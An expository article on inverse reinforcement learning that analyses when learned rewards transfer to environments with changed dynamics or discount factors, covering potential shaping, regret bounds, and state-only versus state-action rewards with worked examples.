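# Reusing learned rewards when the environment's dynamics change

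## Rewards, dynamics and why one behaviour fits many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's objective from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores every step an agent takes, and looks for behaviour that collects a high total score. IRL starts with the behaviour of an expert, often a person, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, but the idea is older. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of its cost function, and that economists in the 1970s tried to work out utility functions from observed choices.

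*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known application in which researchers recorded an expert pilot, inferred the pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight, and used the inferred reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

A learned reward is often used in a different environment from the one where the expert gave the demonstrations. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point to the common case of learning in a simulation whose dynamics differ slightly from those of the real machine. The states and available actions are the same, but an action has slightly different consequences. Many rewards fit the expert's behaviour equally well, and whether the inferred reward still works in the new environment depends on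 which of them the algorithm returned.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for where the agent starts, a transition law P (also called the dynamics), a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a) and the agent receives r(s,a,s′). A reward received t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ.

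A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Its score is the expected discounted reward from the start:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

The value function V_π(s) is the same quantity counted from state s onwards, and Q_π(s,a) is what the agent can expect if it takes action a first and follows π afterwards:

Q_π(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ V_π(s′) ]

V⋆ and Q⋆ are the value functions of an optimal policy. The advantage function, A⋆(s,a) = Q⋆(s,a) − V⋆(s), measures how much worse an action is than the best action in that state if behaviour is optimal afterwards. It is zero for the best actions and negative for the rest, and a policy is optimal if it only takes actions whose advantage is zero.

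The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and action:

η_π(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Let r_P(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) r(s,a,s′) be the expected reward of an action. The score is then a weighted sum, J(π) = Σ η_π(s,a) r_P(s,a). The transition law P affects both η_π, through where the policy takes the agent, and r_P, through the average over next states.

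Real experts make mistakes, so most IRL methods do not assume perfect optimality. A common substitute is the entropy-regularised policy, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

Here H is the Shannon entropy of the action probabilities and α sets the size of the bonus. The solution takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often:

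π(a|s) = exp(Q_α(s,a)/α) / Σₐ′ exp(Q_α(s,a′)/α)

The soft Q-function, Q_α, obeys the usual recursion except that α log Σₐ′ exp(Q_α(s′,a′)/α) replaces the value of the next state. As α shrinks, the policy approaches an optimal one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this model with the example of a fallible traveller, who may prefer a direct train to a route with several changes that is slightly faster if no connection fails. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the version of IRL built on this model as the most popular at the time.

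### Why infer a reward at all

In the IRL problem, an observer knows the states, the actions, γ and usually P, and sees either the expert's policy or a set of recorded trajectories. The observer has to find a reward r̂ that explains this evidence, under some assumption about how the expert's behaviour depends on the true reward r.

An observer who only wanted to reproduce the behaviour could copy the policy directly. The argument for learning a reward instead is that rewards carry over better to new situations. Ng and Russell called the reward, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line repeated in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Arora and Doshi trace the claim to Russell and explain that even a small change in the noise of the transition law can make a copied policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it. Cao and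 colleagues connect the claim to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that people's decision rules shift when the conditions around them shift, so a model fitted to the old rules will mispredict.

Suppose a robot can reach its charging station by a short path beside a stairwell or by a longer route. The true reward is 10 for arriving by the short path, 8 for arriving by the long route and −100 for falling down the stairs, and each of these outcomes ends the task. On a dry floor the robot never slips, so the short path is better by 2. On a wet floor it slips off the short path and falls down the stairs one time in ten, so that path is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, while the long route is still worth 8. A policy copied from the dry floor still takes the short path, but a planner that has the true reward and the new dynamics takes the long route.

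The argument is sound for the true reward. IRL, however, delivers r̂, and the expert's behaviour does not single out r.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

In the simplest case, every step earns the same reward c. Every policy then has a return of c/(1 − γ), so all policies are optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell noticed that an all-zero reward explains any demonstration. Their *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, which later work calls the feasible reward set.

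Another degenerate solution gives the agent one point whenever it does what the expert would have done in that state, and nothing otherwise. This reward only restates the expert's policy. Under any dynamics, that policy earns a point at every step, which no other policy can beat, so an agent that optimises this reward on the wet floor will take the short path.

Potential shaping is less obviously degenerate. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, the potential, and add

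γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of every transition. One can think of Φ as a deposit: the agent hands over Φ(s) on leaving s and receives Φ(s′), discounted by one step, on reaching s′. Designers of reinforcement learning systems use such terms as hints, to draw an agent towards promising states before it has found the real reward.

Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged because its effect on the return depends only on the starting state. Along any trajectory, the discounted shaping terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Neighbouring terms cancel, so the first n steps sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded on a finite set of states, γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes as n grows, and shaping changes the discounted return of the whole trajectory by exactly −Φ(s₀). So for every policy, V_π(s) and Q_π(s,a) both fall by Φ(s). Their difference, the ranking of actions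 in each state and the optimal policies therefore stay the same. The constant reward is a special case, because shaping the zero reward with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state gives a reward of c everywhere.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the MDP, potential shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed not to make suboptimal policies look best. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in hand-made hints to bonuses that were not differences of a potential.

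The proof doesn't depend on P, so shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any transition law, as long as the agent receives the shaping term for the state it actually reaches. Many IRL methods write the reward as a function of only s and a. The shaping term must then be an average over next states, γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This average depends on the source dynamics, so it can change which policies are optimal when the dynamics change.

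A reward that depends on the next state can also be changed in another way without affecting behaviour. Under a fixed P, the recursion for Q depends on the reward only through its average r_P(s,a), so any change to r(s,a,s′) that keeps this average for every state and action leaves behaviour the same. Skalse and colleagues named this S′-redistribution. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and earns 1 in both cases, a reward of 3 for one state and −1 for the other has the same average and supports the same behaviour. If the probability of reaching the state that earns 3 then drops to 0.1, the average of the new reward falls from 1 to −0.6.

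S′-redistribution also lets the reward of an impossible transition take any value, since a transition with probability zero contributes nothing to the average. On the dry floor, the fall from the short path is impossible, so an IRL algorithm given only dry-floor demonstrations could assign it a reward of −100, 0 or a large bonus and fit the data equally well.

### What a noisy expert reveals

An expert who sometimes takes second-best actions reveals more about its reward than a perfect one. If the robot's expert always takes the short path, an observer learns only that the short path is better. The long way might be worth 8 or −500. An entropy-regularised expert with α = 1 takes the short path about 88 per cent of the time and the long way about 12 per cent. The logarithm of those odds is 2, which is exactly the difference in value between the two paths. A constant reward no longer fits,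 because it predicts an even split.

The observer still cannot tell 10 and 8 from 2 and 0. In general, rearranging the formula for the policy gives

α log π(a|s) = Q_α(s,a) − V_α(s)

where V_α(s) = α log Σₐ′ exp(Q_α(s,a′)/α) is the soft value of the state. The behaviour determines the soft Q-function up to one unknown number per state. Potential shaping moves exactly that number. Subtracting Φ(s) from every Q_α(s,a) lowers the soft value of s by Φ(s), the recursion still balances for the shaped reward, and the action probabilities do not change.

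Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards produce the same entropy-regularised policy exactly when they differ by a combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution. To see why no other differences are possible, suppose two rewards produce the same policy. Their soft Q-functions then differ by a function of the state alone, and shaping one of the rewards with that function as the potential makes the soft Q-functions equal. By the soft Bellman equation, the shaped reward and the other reward must then have the same average r_P(s,a) for every state and action, which by definition means they differ only by S′-redistribution.

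Cao and colleagues put the same ambiguity as a formula for rewards on states and actions. For any function v of the state, the reward

α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

yields the policy π and has v as its soft value function. With v = 0 it becomes α log π(a|s), and an agent that optimises this reward with the same entropy bonus reproduces π under any dynamics, another copied policy in disguise.

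With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward on states and actions consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The other 100 are the values of v, which the policy does not determine. If the reward may also depend on the next state, it consists of 40,000 numbers, but the policy still supplies only 300. These counts assume that the observer knows α. If α is unknown, the scale of the reward is also undetermined, because doubling both the reward and α gives the same behaviour.

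The ambiguity matters little as long as the dynamics stay the same. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards which differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution rank all policies identically under the given dynamics P, so optimising either gives the same result. The behaviour of a perfectly optimal expert is enough to recover the optimal policies, but in almost every MDP it is not enough to rank the others. Both guarantees assume that the expert behaves as the model says, which Skalse and Abate consider unrealistic for people.

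### Transfer and regret

Transfer is the case where the dynamics do not stay the same. A learner infers r̂ from an expert who acts under the source law P. A planner then computes a policy π̂ that is optimal for r̂ under the target law P′. The states, the actions, γ and the true reward r are common to both environments. The regret after transfer is the true reward lost by following π̂ in the target environment:

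regret = J_P′(π⋆) − J_P′(π̂)

Both scores use r, and π⋆ is optimal for r under P′, so regret is never negative. It is zero when π̂ does as well as π⋆.

In the robot example, suppose r̂ agrees with r except that it assigns 0 to the fall. On the dry floor, both rewards lead to the same choice and regret is zero. On the wet floor, the short path is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under r̂ and the long way is worth 8, so the planner picks the short path. The true value of the short path is −1, so regret is 8 − (−1) = 9. Skalse and Abate divide regret by the gap between the best and worst policies to make tasks on different scales comparable. That gap is also 9 here, so the normalised regret is 1, its maximum. When r̂ has several optimal policies, regret depends on how the planner breaks ties. With a constant r̂, regret on the wet floor could be 0 or 9, so a guarantee has to cover the worst choice.

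The numerical distance between r̂ and r would be a misleading substitute for regret. Multiplying a reward by a thousand moves it far from the original without changing any decision, while a tiny reward is close to its negative even though the two rank all policies in opposite order. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is no better, as Arora and Doshi observe, because a single wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. They too recommend comparing values under the true reward. Computing regret requires knowing r, so it can be used in proofs and in test environments whose designers wrote the reward, but not by a user who turned to IRL because they had no reward.

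## How a harmless shaping term becomes harmful

A reward that depends only on the state and action can absorb a shaping term only as its average under the source dynamics:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Demonstrations from the source environment cannot distinguish this reward from r. Skalse and colleagues note that when the dynamics are deterministic, the action fixes the next state, so a state-action reward can absorb any shaping term exactly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) point out that the averaged term consists of ordinary shaping with Φ plus an S′-redistribution that replaces γΦ(s′) with its mean under P. Only the redistribution depends on P.

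*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) shows that, for deterministic dynamics, r̂ and r can have different optimal policies once the dynamics change so that an action leads to a different state. The paper does not bound how much an agent can lose, but a bound can be derived in a few lines.

### The error term and a bound on regret

Assume that the true reward depends only on the state and action, so that it keeps its values when the dynamics change. A correctly shaped reward for the target environment would use P′ in the average:

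r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P′(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learned reward r̂ equals this reward plus an error:

e(s,a) = γ Σₛ′ [ P(s′|s,a) − P′(s′|s,a) ] Φ(s′)

The error is the credit an action still receives for the states it used to reach, minus the credit it should receive for the states it reaches now. Suppose a robot learned its reward in a corridor that leads to a charger, and Φ rises with every cell towards the charger. In the target environment, a door halfway along the corridor is closed. Driving forward at the door leaves the robot where it is, but the robot still gets credit under r̂ for advancing one cell. The error is γ times the difference in Φ between its cell and the next, and the robot receives this extra reward every time it pushes against the door.

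Proper shaping adds the same amount to every policy's score, so no policy gains by looping, although single steps around a loop may still earn a positive shaping reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The errors e(s,a) do not add the same amount to every policy's score, so a policy can gain by looping.

To bound the regret, take any policy π in the target environment and let Ĵ(π) be its score under r̂. Then

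Ĵ(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)] + Σ η_π(s,a) e(s,a)

where J is the true score and η_π the occupancy measure, both under P′. The middle term is the same for all policies. Since π̂ is optimal for r̂, Ĵ(π⋆) is at most Ĵ(π̂), and rearranging gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ Σ [ η_π̂(s,a) − η_π⋆(s,a) ] e(s,a)

Each occupancy measure sums to 1/(1 − γ), so neither policy can accumulate more than max|e|/(1 − γ) of error in either direction. Therefore

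regret ≤ 2 max|e(s,a)| / (1 − γ)

Adding the same constant to every e(s,a) does not change the difference between the two policies, so we can replace 2 max|e| with the gap between the largest and smallest values of e, which is sometimes much smaller.

How large can e be? Let δ be the largest share of probability that moves to different next states for any state and action, that is, the maximum of ½ Σₛ′ |P(s′|s,a) − P′(s′|s,a)|. Then

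|e(s,a)| ≤ γ δ (max Φ − min Φ)

The error is zero wherever the dynamics have not changed, and zero everywhere if Φ is constant. It becomes large when an action's outcomes shift between states with very different potentials.

The expert's behaviour does not limit the range of Φ. If Φ is the optimal value function V⋆, for example, then r̂ is the advantage function A⋆, which is defined as r + γ Σ P V⋆ − V⋆. With true rewards between 0 and 1, V⋆ can vary by as much as 1/(1 − γ) across states, and the regret bound becomes 2γδ/(1 − γ)². No policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ) in such a task, so the bound is uninformative once δ exceeds (1 − γ)/(2γ). That threshold is a shift of about 5.6 per cent of probability for γ = 0.9 and about half a per cent for γ = 0.99. This is a worst case, in which the altered actions come up at nearly every step, but it means that a small change in the dynamics does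 not guarantee a small loss when the task has a long horizon.

### A worked example with three states

An agent starts in state S and can choose L or R. Under P, L leads to state G and R leads to state D, and the agent then stays there forever. The reward is 1 per step in G and 0 in S and D, and γ is 0.9. The value of G is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the value of D is 0, and the value of S is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The advantage of L in S is therefore 0, and the advantage of R is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9. The advantage in G and D is 0 because the agent has no choice there.

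Now let P′ swap the two actions, so that L leads to D and R leads to G. The best policy takes R and earns 9. A planner that uses the old advantages as its reward assigns 0 to L, −9 to R and 0 to everything afterwards. It therefore takes L, reaches D and earns nothing. The regret is 9, the gap between the best and worst policies.

Two other rewards explain the expert equally well and give the right answer. The first depends only on the state and is 1 in G and 0 elsewhere. The second uses the same potential as the advantage, Φ = V⋆, but evaluates it at the actual next state. The reward for moving from S to G is then 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and the reward for moving from S to D is 0 − 9 = −9, whichever action the agent took. The reward for each step in G is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0.

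| Reward given to the planner | Score of L under P′ | Score of R under P′ | Choice | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-only reward | 0 | 9 | R | 9 |
| Advantage, as a state-action reward | 0 | −9 | L | 0 |
| Shaping on the actual next state | −9 | 0 | R | 9 |

The reward with shaping on the next state passes only if it has the right value for the transition where L leads to D. That transition never occurs under P, so a learned reward could have any value there.

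In this example e(S,L) = 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 9 and e(S,R) = −9, so the bound allows a regret of 2 × 9/0.1 = 180, twenty times the actual regret. Most of the gap arises because the agent passes through S only once, while the bound assumes that it makes the error at every step.

The bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose the agent moves between G and D forever by pressing one of two buttons. Under P, "up" leads to G and "down" leads to D from either state, and P′ swaps the two destinations. G still pays 1 per step, so the values under P are 10 for G and 9 for D. Take half of these as the potential, 5 and 4.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for "up" and −0.45 for "down", so the bound is 2 × 0.45/0.1 = 9. Under r̂ and P′, the two buttons have equal value in both states. A planner that breaks the tie in favour of "up" spends its time in D and earns 9 less than the optimal policy, a loss equal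 to the bound.

### When the learned reward is the expert's log-policy

In the three-state example, the planner chose the old action because its reward was the advantage function. Advantages are never positive, so no policy can score above 0, and a policy scores exactly 0 if it always takes actions whose advantage is 0, which are the expert's optimal actions in the source environment. This does not depend on the transition law, so the planner repeats the old behaviour under any dynamics.

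The same thing happens with a noisy expert. Let π_E be an entropy-regularised expert's policy, with every action having some probability, and suppose that the learned reward is

r̂(s,a) = α log π_E(a|s)

Consider a planner that uses the same entropy bonus α under an arbitrary transition law P′. Its soft Q-function must satisfy

Q(s,a) = α log π_E(a|s) + γ Σₛ′ P′(s′|s,a) V(s′), with V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

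If V(s) = 0 in every state, the sum over next states disappears and Q(s,a) = α log π_E(a|s). Putting this into the formula for V gives α log Σₐ π_E(a|s) = α log 1 = 0, so V = 0 solves the soft Bellman equation. It is the only bounded solution when γ is below 1. The planner's policy is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), which is π_E(a|s).

We can also combine the reward and the entropy bonus at each step to write the planner's objective as −α times the discounted sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its own policy and π_E. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only if they match. The planner can always bring the sum to zero by copying the expert, whatever the environment's dynamics.

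In the three-state example with α = 1, the expert takes R about once in 8,100 visits to S. After the swap, R is the only way to reach G, but an agent trained on the log-policy reward will still take it at about the same rate.

A learned reward can easily end up in this form. Fu and colleagues showed that the simplest state-action version of their adversarial method, which trains a classifier to tell expert steps from the learner's own, converges to log π_E if training fully succeeds. They then learned rewards in randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, drew a new transition law and optimised a policy for the same reward. With the state-action reward, the new policy did only marginally better than choosing actions at random, while with a state-only reward it did as well as with the true one. The environments were tiny and the true reward depended only on the state, which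 suited the state-only method. The state-action result is about what you would expect from the proof, since a policy copied into an unrelated environment is unlikely to do much better than random choice.

The proof assumes that the planner uses the expert's temperature α. Gleave and Toyer remark that rescaling a reward changes the entropy-regularised policy, and that a factor above 1 tends to make it less random. With another temperature, or with no entropy bonus, the planner's choice does depend on the dynamics, but not in a useful way. In states where the expert nearly always chose the same action, the best available log-probability is close to 0. Where the expert chose evenly between two equally good actions, it is log ½, about −0.69, at every step. A planner without the bonus therefore favours states in which the expert was predictable. The hidden potential offsets this preference exactly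 under P, but generally not under P′.

Log-policy rewards can still be useful while the dynamics stay the same. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, first clone the expert's policy and then use α log(q/p) as a reward, where q is the cloned policy and p is a default policy that q should match away from the data. The reward is positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in the same states, and about zero in unfamiliar states, so it encourages the agent to return to situations the expert has shown. They use it to improve the clone with further experience. If this refinement stage used the original temperature and replaced the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from p, the exact solution would again be the clone, by the same calculation as above. Their algorithm has a separate temperature for this stage.

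*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) builds on the same reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar reward for fine-tuned models. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, the model's log-probability of an action equals the true reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. In each case the hidden potential is a value function, and the claim that optimising the log-policy also optimises the true reward holds for the dynamics that produced the demonstrations.

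A log-policy reward can even predict new behaviour when used with the source dynamics. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus prove that log π_E gives the correct difference in value between any two policies under the source transition law and discount factor. This lets them predict, for example, how the same agent would choose after a platform removes an option. They add that comparisons under a different transition law or discount factor generally need further assumptions.

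Knowing both transition laws is not enough to repair the reward by subtracting e before using it under P′, because e also contains Φ, which the expert's behaviour does not determine. Determining Φ requires outside knowledge. Van der Laan and colleagues show that if the true reward of one action is known in every state, say because declining an offer is worth nothing, the policy and the source dynamics determine the rest of the reward. The accuracy of the result then depends on the assumption about that action.

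### A changed discount factor

Shaping on the actual next state survives any change of dynamics, but not a change in γ. Suppose a reward contains γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and the planner discounts by γ₂. In the deposit picture, the agent receives γ₁Φ(s′) on arriving in s′ and hands back Φ(s′) one step later. Seen from the moment of arrival, the repayment is worth γ₂Φ(s′). The two amounts cancel only if γ₁ = γ₂, and otherwise something is left over at every step. Summed along a trajectory, the shaping terms come to

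−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) Σₜ γ₂ᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁)

The planner behaves as if every transition gave an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′). By the same reasoning as before, the regret is at most |γ₁ − γ₂| (max Φ − min Φ)/(1 − γ₂).

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or walk down a corridor and collect a reward of 2 ten steps later. An expert with γ = 0.9 values the later reward at 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70, so it takes the 1. A planner with γ = 0.99 and the true reward would value it at about 1.81 and walk. But if the learned reward is the true one shaped with the expert's value function, entering the corridor earns 0.9 × 0.77 − 1 ≈ −0.30, where 0.77 and 1 are the expert's values after and before that step. Every other step, including taking the immediate reward, earns 0. No discount factor can then make the corridor worthwhile, so the planner takes the immediate reward and gets about 0.81 less true discounted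 reward than it would by walking.

Shaping has moved the corridor's reward earlier, discounting it at the expert's discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give the same explanation for an example where shaping under one discount factor changes the ordering of policies under another.

Their 2022 paper proves a general version. If a model of the expert predicts the same behaviour for rewards that differ by shaping under γ₁, then matching the expert does not guarantee the right optimal policies under any other γ₂, unless the agent's actions have no influence on where it goes. There are exceptions when more is known about the reward. For example, if only one transition has nonzero reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to γ surprising,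 since researchers tend to choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and it can be hard to tell afterwards which one an expert used. They expected a nearly correct value to give nearly correct policies. The leftover term is proportional to γ₁ − γ₂, so this expectation holds when Φ varies little, but even a modest difference can matter when Φ varies as widely as a long-horizon value function.

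## Rewards on states, on actions and on transitions

An advantage function misleads a planner because it depends on the action, so it can encode where that action led under the old dynamics. The designer of an IRL method can prevent this by restricting the reward's inputs. The usual choices are a reward on states, r(s), on states and actions, r(s,a), or on whole transitions, r(s,a,s′). A reward with fewer inputs can encode less information specific to the source environment, but it can also represent fewer true rewards.

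### Why state-only rewards can transfer

Suppose the true reward is r(s), and an IRL method returns another state-only reward r̂(s) that produces the same entropy-regularised policy under P. The soft Q-functions then differ by some function Φ of the state. Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

r̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the averaged shaping term again, but now the left side does not depend on a. The equation must hold for every action, so all actions available in a state must lead to the same expected potential. If the dynamics are deterministic and one action leads from s to x while another leads from s to y, then Φ(x) = Φ(y).

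Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can reach either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. Dynamics satisfy their decomposability condition if all states are linked. Φ must then have the same value in every state, so r̂ equals r plus a constant. Adding a constant to the reward never changes the optimal policy, so r̂ is disentangled with respect to all dynamics (their Theorem 5.1).

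The condition is easy to meet in many environments. In a corridor where a robot can stay in its cell or move to the next one, every cell is linked to its neighbours. More generally, the condition holds if the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay put in every state. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) relies on the same theorem for a method that needs only the states an expert visits.

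### States that alternate

The condition fails when the agent alternates between two groups of states whatever it does. Cao and colleagues point out that one can then add c to the reward of every state in one group and subtract c/γ from the reward of every state in the other without changing behaviour. An agent that gains c loses c/γ one step later, which discounts to exactly c. States in different groups have no common predecessor, so their potentials need not be equal.

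Suppose a delivery robot drives from its depot to one of two customers and back. The true reward is 1 at customer 1 and 0 at customer 2. The robot also has a "wait" action, but in the source environment a dispatch system never lets it idle, so "wait" sends it to customer 2. With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, a learned reward could be 0.5 at the depot, 0.44 at customer 1 and −0.56 at customer 2.

In the target environment, there is no dispatch system and "wait" leaves the robot at the depot. Serving customer 1 repeatedly is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74 from the depot, under both the true and the learned reward. Waiting is worth 0 under the true reward but 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 under the learned one. A robot that optimizes the learned reward therefore never leaves the depot and earns no true reward.

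Turn-based games have this structure, and so does any environment whose state includes a clock. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows more generally that if some state variable evolves independently of the actions and the rest of the state, the reward is not identifiable up to a constant, however many experts the learner observes. For example, a potential that depends only on the weather has the same expected next value for every action. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent cannot influence the variable in the target environment either, because every policy then collects the same bonus. It can matter if, say, a traffic light runs on a timer in the source environment but responds to approaching cars in the target.

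### Random transitions

When transitions are random, decomposability is not enough for Theorem 5.1. The proof uses equal expected potentials to conclude that all successors of a state have equal potentials, which follows only if the actions can separate those successors.

Consider three states, L, M and R, with true rewards 0, 0.5 and 1. From every state, one action leads to M and the other leads to L or R with equal probability. Every state can reach all three, so the decomposability condition holds. The two actions are equally good, so a noisy expert takes each half the time. Rewards of 1 in L, 0.5 in M and 0 in R would produce the same behaviour, since the expert never gets to choose between L and R. If one action leads to L and the other to R in the target environment, a planner using these reversed rewards will go to L at every step. With γ = 0.9, its discounted return is 9 lower than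 the best policy's, and no policy does worse.

Cao and colleagues criticise the original condition for leaving the role of actions unclear, and give an exact one. Suppose the dynamics and a noisy expert's full policy are known. A state-only reward is then identifiable up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same for all actions in each state. Decomposability is sufficient if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. The example above fails the second condition because it has two actions and three possible next states. Skalse and Abate show that if actions have no influence on the next state, a state-only reward gives every policy the same value. The expert's behaviour then contains no information about the reward.

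In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose replacing decomposability with a condition on a single matrix, the transition probabilities averaged over the expert's policy. As γ approaches 1, this matrix minus the identity must have rank one less than the number of states, which holds when the expert's path always settles in the same group of states. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) call the condition necessary and sufficient, and argue that large random environments almost always meet it.

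The averaging removes the differences between actions, which are the only evidence about a state-only reward. If every action leads to every state with equal probability, the matrix passes the rank test but every state-only reward fits the expert, so the condition isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary either. The 2024 paper that introduced it gives an example with three states, where the agent never leaves state 1 or state 3 once it is there, and moves from state 2 to each of the three with probability ⅓. This matrix fails the test. But if the probabilities of ⅓ come from an expert choosing evenly among three deterministic actions, all three states must have the same potential, so the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant.

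### What a state-only reward cannot represent

Suppose a robot can lift a box onto a shelf quickly, with an energy penalty of 5, or slowly, with a penalty of 1. The box ends up on the shelf either way. An expert with α = 1 lifts slowly about 98 per cent of the time, but under any state-only reward it would choose each speed equally often.

Cao and colleagues derive a test for whether a state-only reward can explain a policy. Pick a reference action a₀. There must be a function v of the state such that, for every state and action,

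α log( π(a|s) / π(a₀|s) ) = γ Σₛ′ [ P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a₀) ] v(s′)

With 100 states and 4 actions, this gives 300 equations in 100 unknowns, so the equations have no solution for most policies. In the lifting example, the right side is 0 because both actions have the same result, but the left side is 4 for the slow lift relative to the fast one.

A policy can also pass the test when the true reward depends on the action. Suppose a heavy door leads to room X and a light door leads to room Y. Opening the heavy door gives a reward of −3, opening the light door gives 0, and the rooms are equally good. A state-only reward that is 3/γ lower in X than in Y explains the expert perfectly, because it moves the penalty for opening the heavy door to the room behind it. If the rooms are swapped in the target environment, the planner opens the heavy door to reach Y and receives −3.

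In 2017, Fu and colleagues compared state-only and state-action rewards on four simulated control tasks where the dynamics did not change. On Half-Cheetah, a running task, the agent scored 892 with the state-only reward and 1,840 with the state-action reward, while the expert scored 1,811. The state-only reward also did worse on the other three tasks, but by much less. Half-Cheetah's true reward penalizes large actions, which may explain part of the gap. Training with state-only rewards may also be harder. In 2020, Ni and colleagues gave all their baselines state-only rewards and found that the adversarial method Fu and colleagues had used performed poorly even after extensive tuning.

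A designer can sometimes add the missing information to the state, such as the energy used in the last step. If the target robot has a more efficient motor, the energy reading falls and so does the penalty. But adding the whole previous state and action turns a state-only reward into a reward on transitions. Theorem 5.1 then no longer applies, because it requires all states to be linked through common predecessors, and two of these enlarged states can share a predecessor only if they record the same previous state.

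### Must a fully transferable reward be state-only?

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, Theorem 5.2. If a reward r̂(s,a,s′) leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics, it must be a function of the state alone. Their proof uses an environment where the agent goes from S to A or B and then returns to S. The true reward is 1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B. A second reward gives these amounts one step earlier, for the actions that lead to A and B. Both rewards have the same optimal policy when γ is 1, as the proof assumes. But if the two actions swap destinations, an agent that optimizes the second reward goes to B.

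This example shows that one action-dependent reward fails to transfer, but the theorem covers all action-dependent rewards. The appendix assumes that the true reward is state-only. Without this assumption, the true reward can itself be a counterexample. If lifting a box quickly carries a penalty of 5 under any dynamics, the true reward depends on the action and still transfers. Even with the assumption, the theorem is false for rewards on transitions, because r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state but has the same optimal policies as r(s) under all dynamics.

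A correct version holds for entropy-regularised policies with a fixed α, and its proof is short. Let d(s,a,s′) = r̂(s,a,s′) − r(s,a,s′), and suppose r̂ and r give the same policy under every transition law. Then for each law there is a function g of the state such that E[d(s,a,s′)] = g(s) − γE[g(s′)], where the expectations are over s′.

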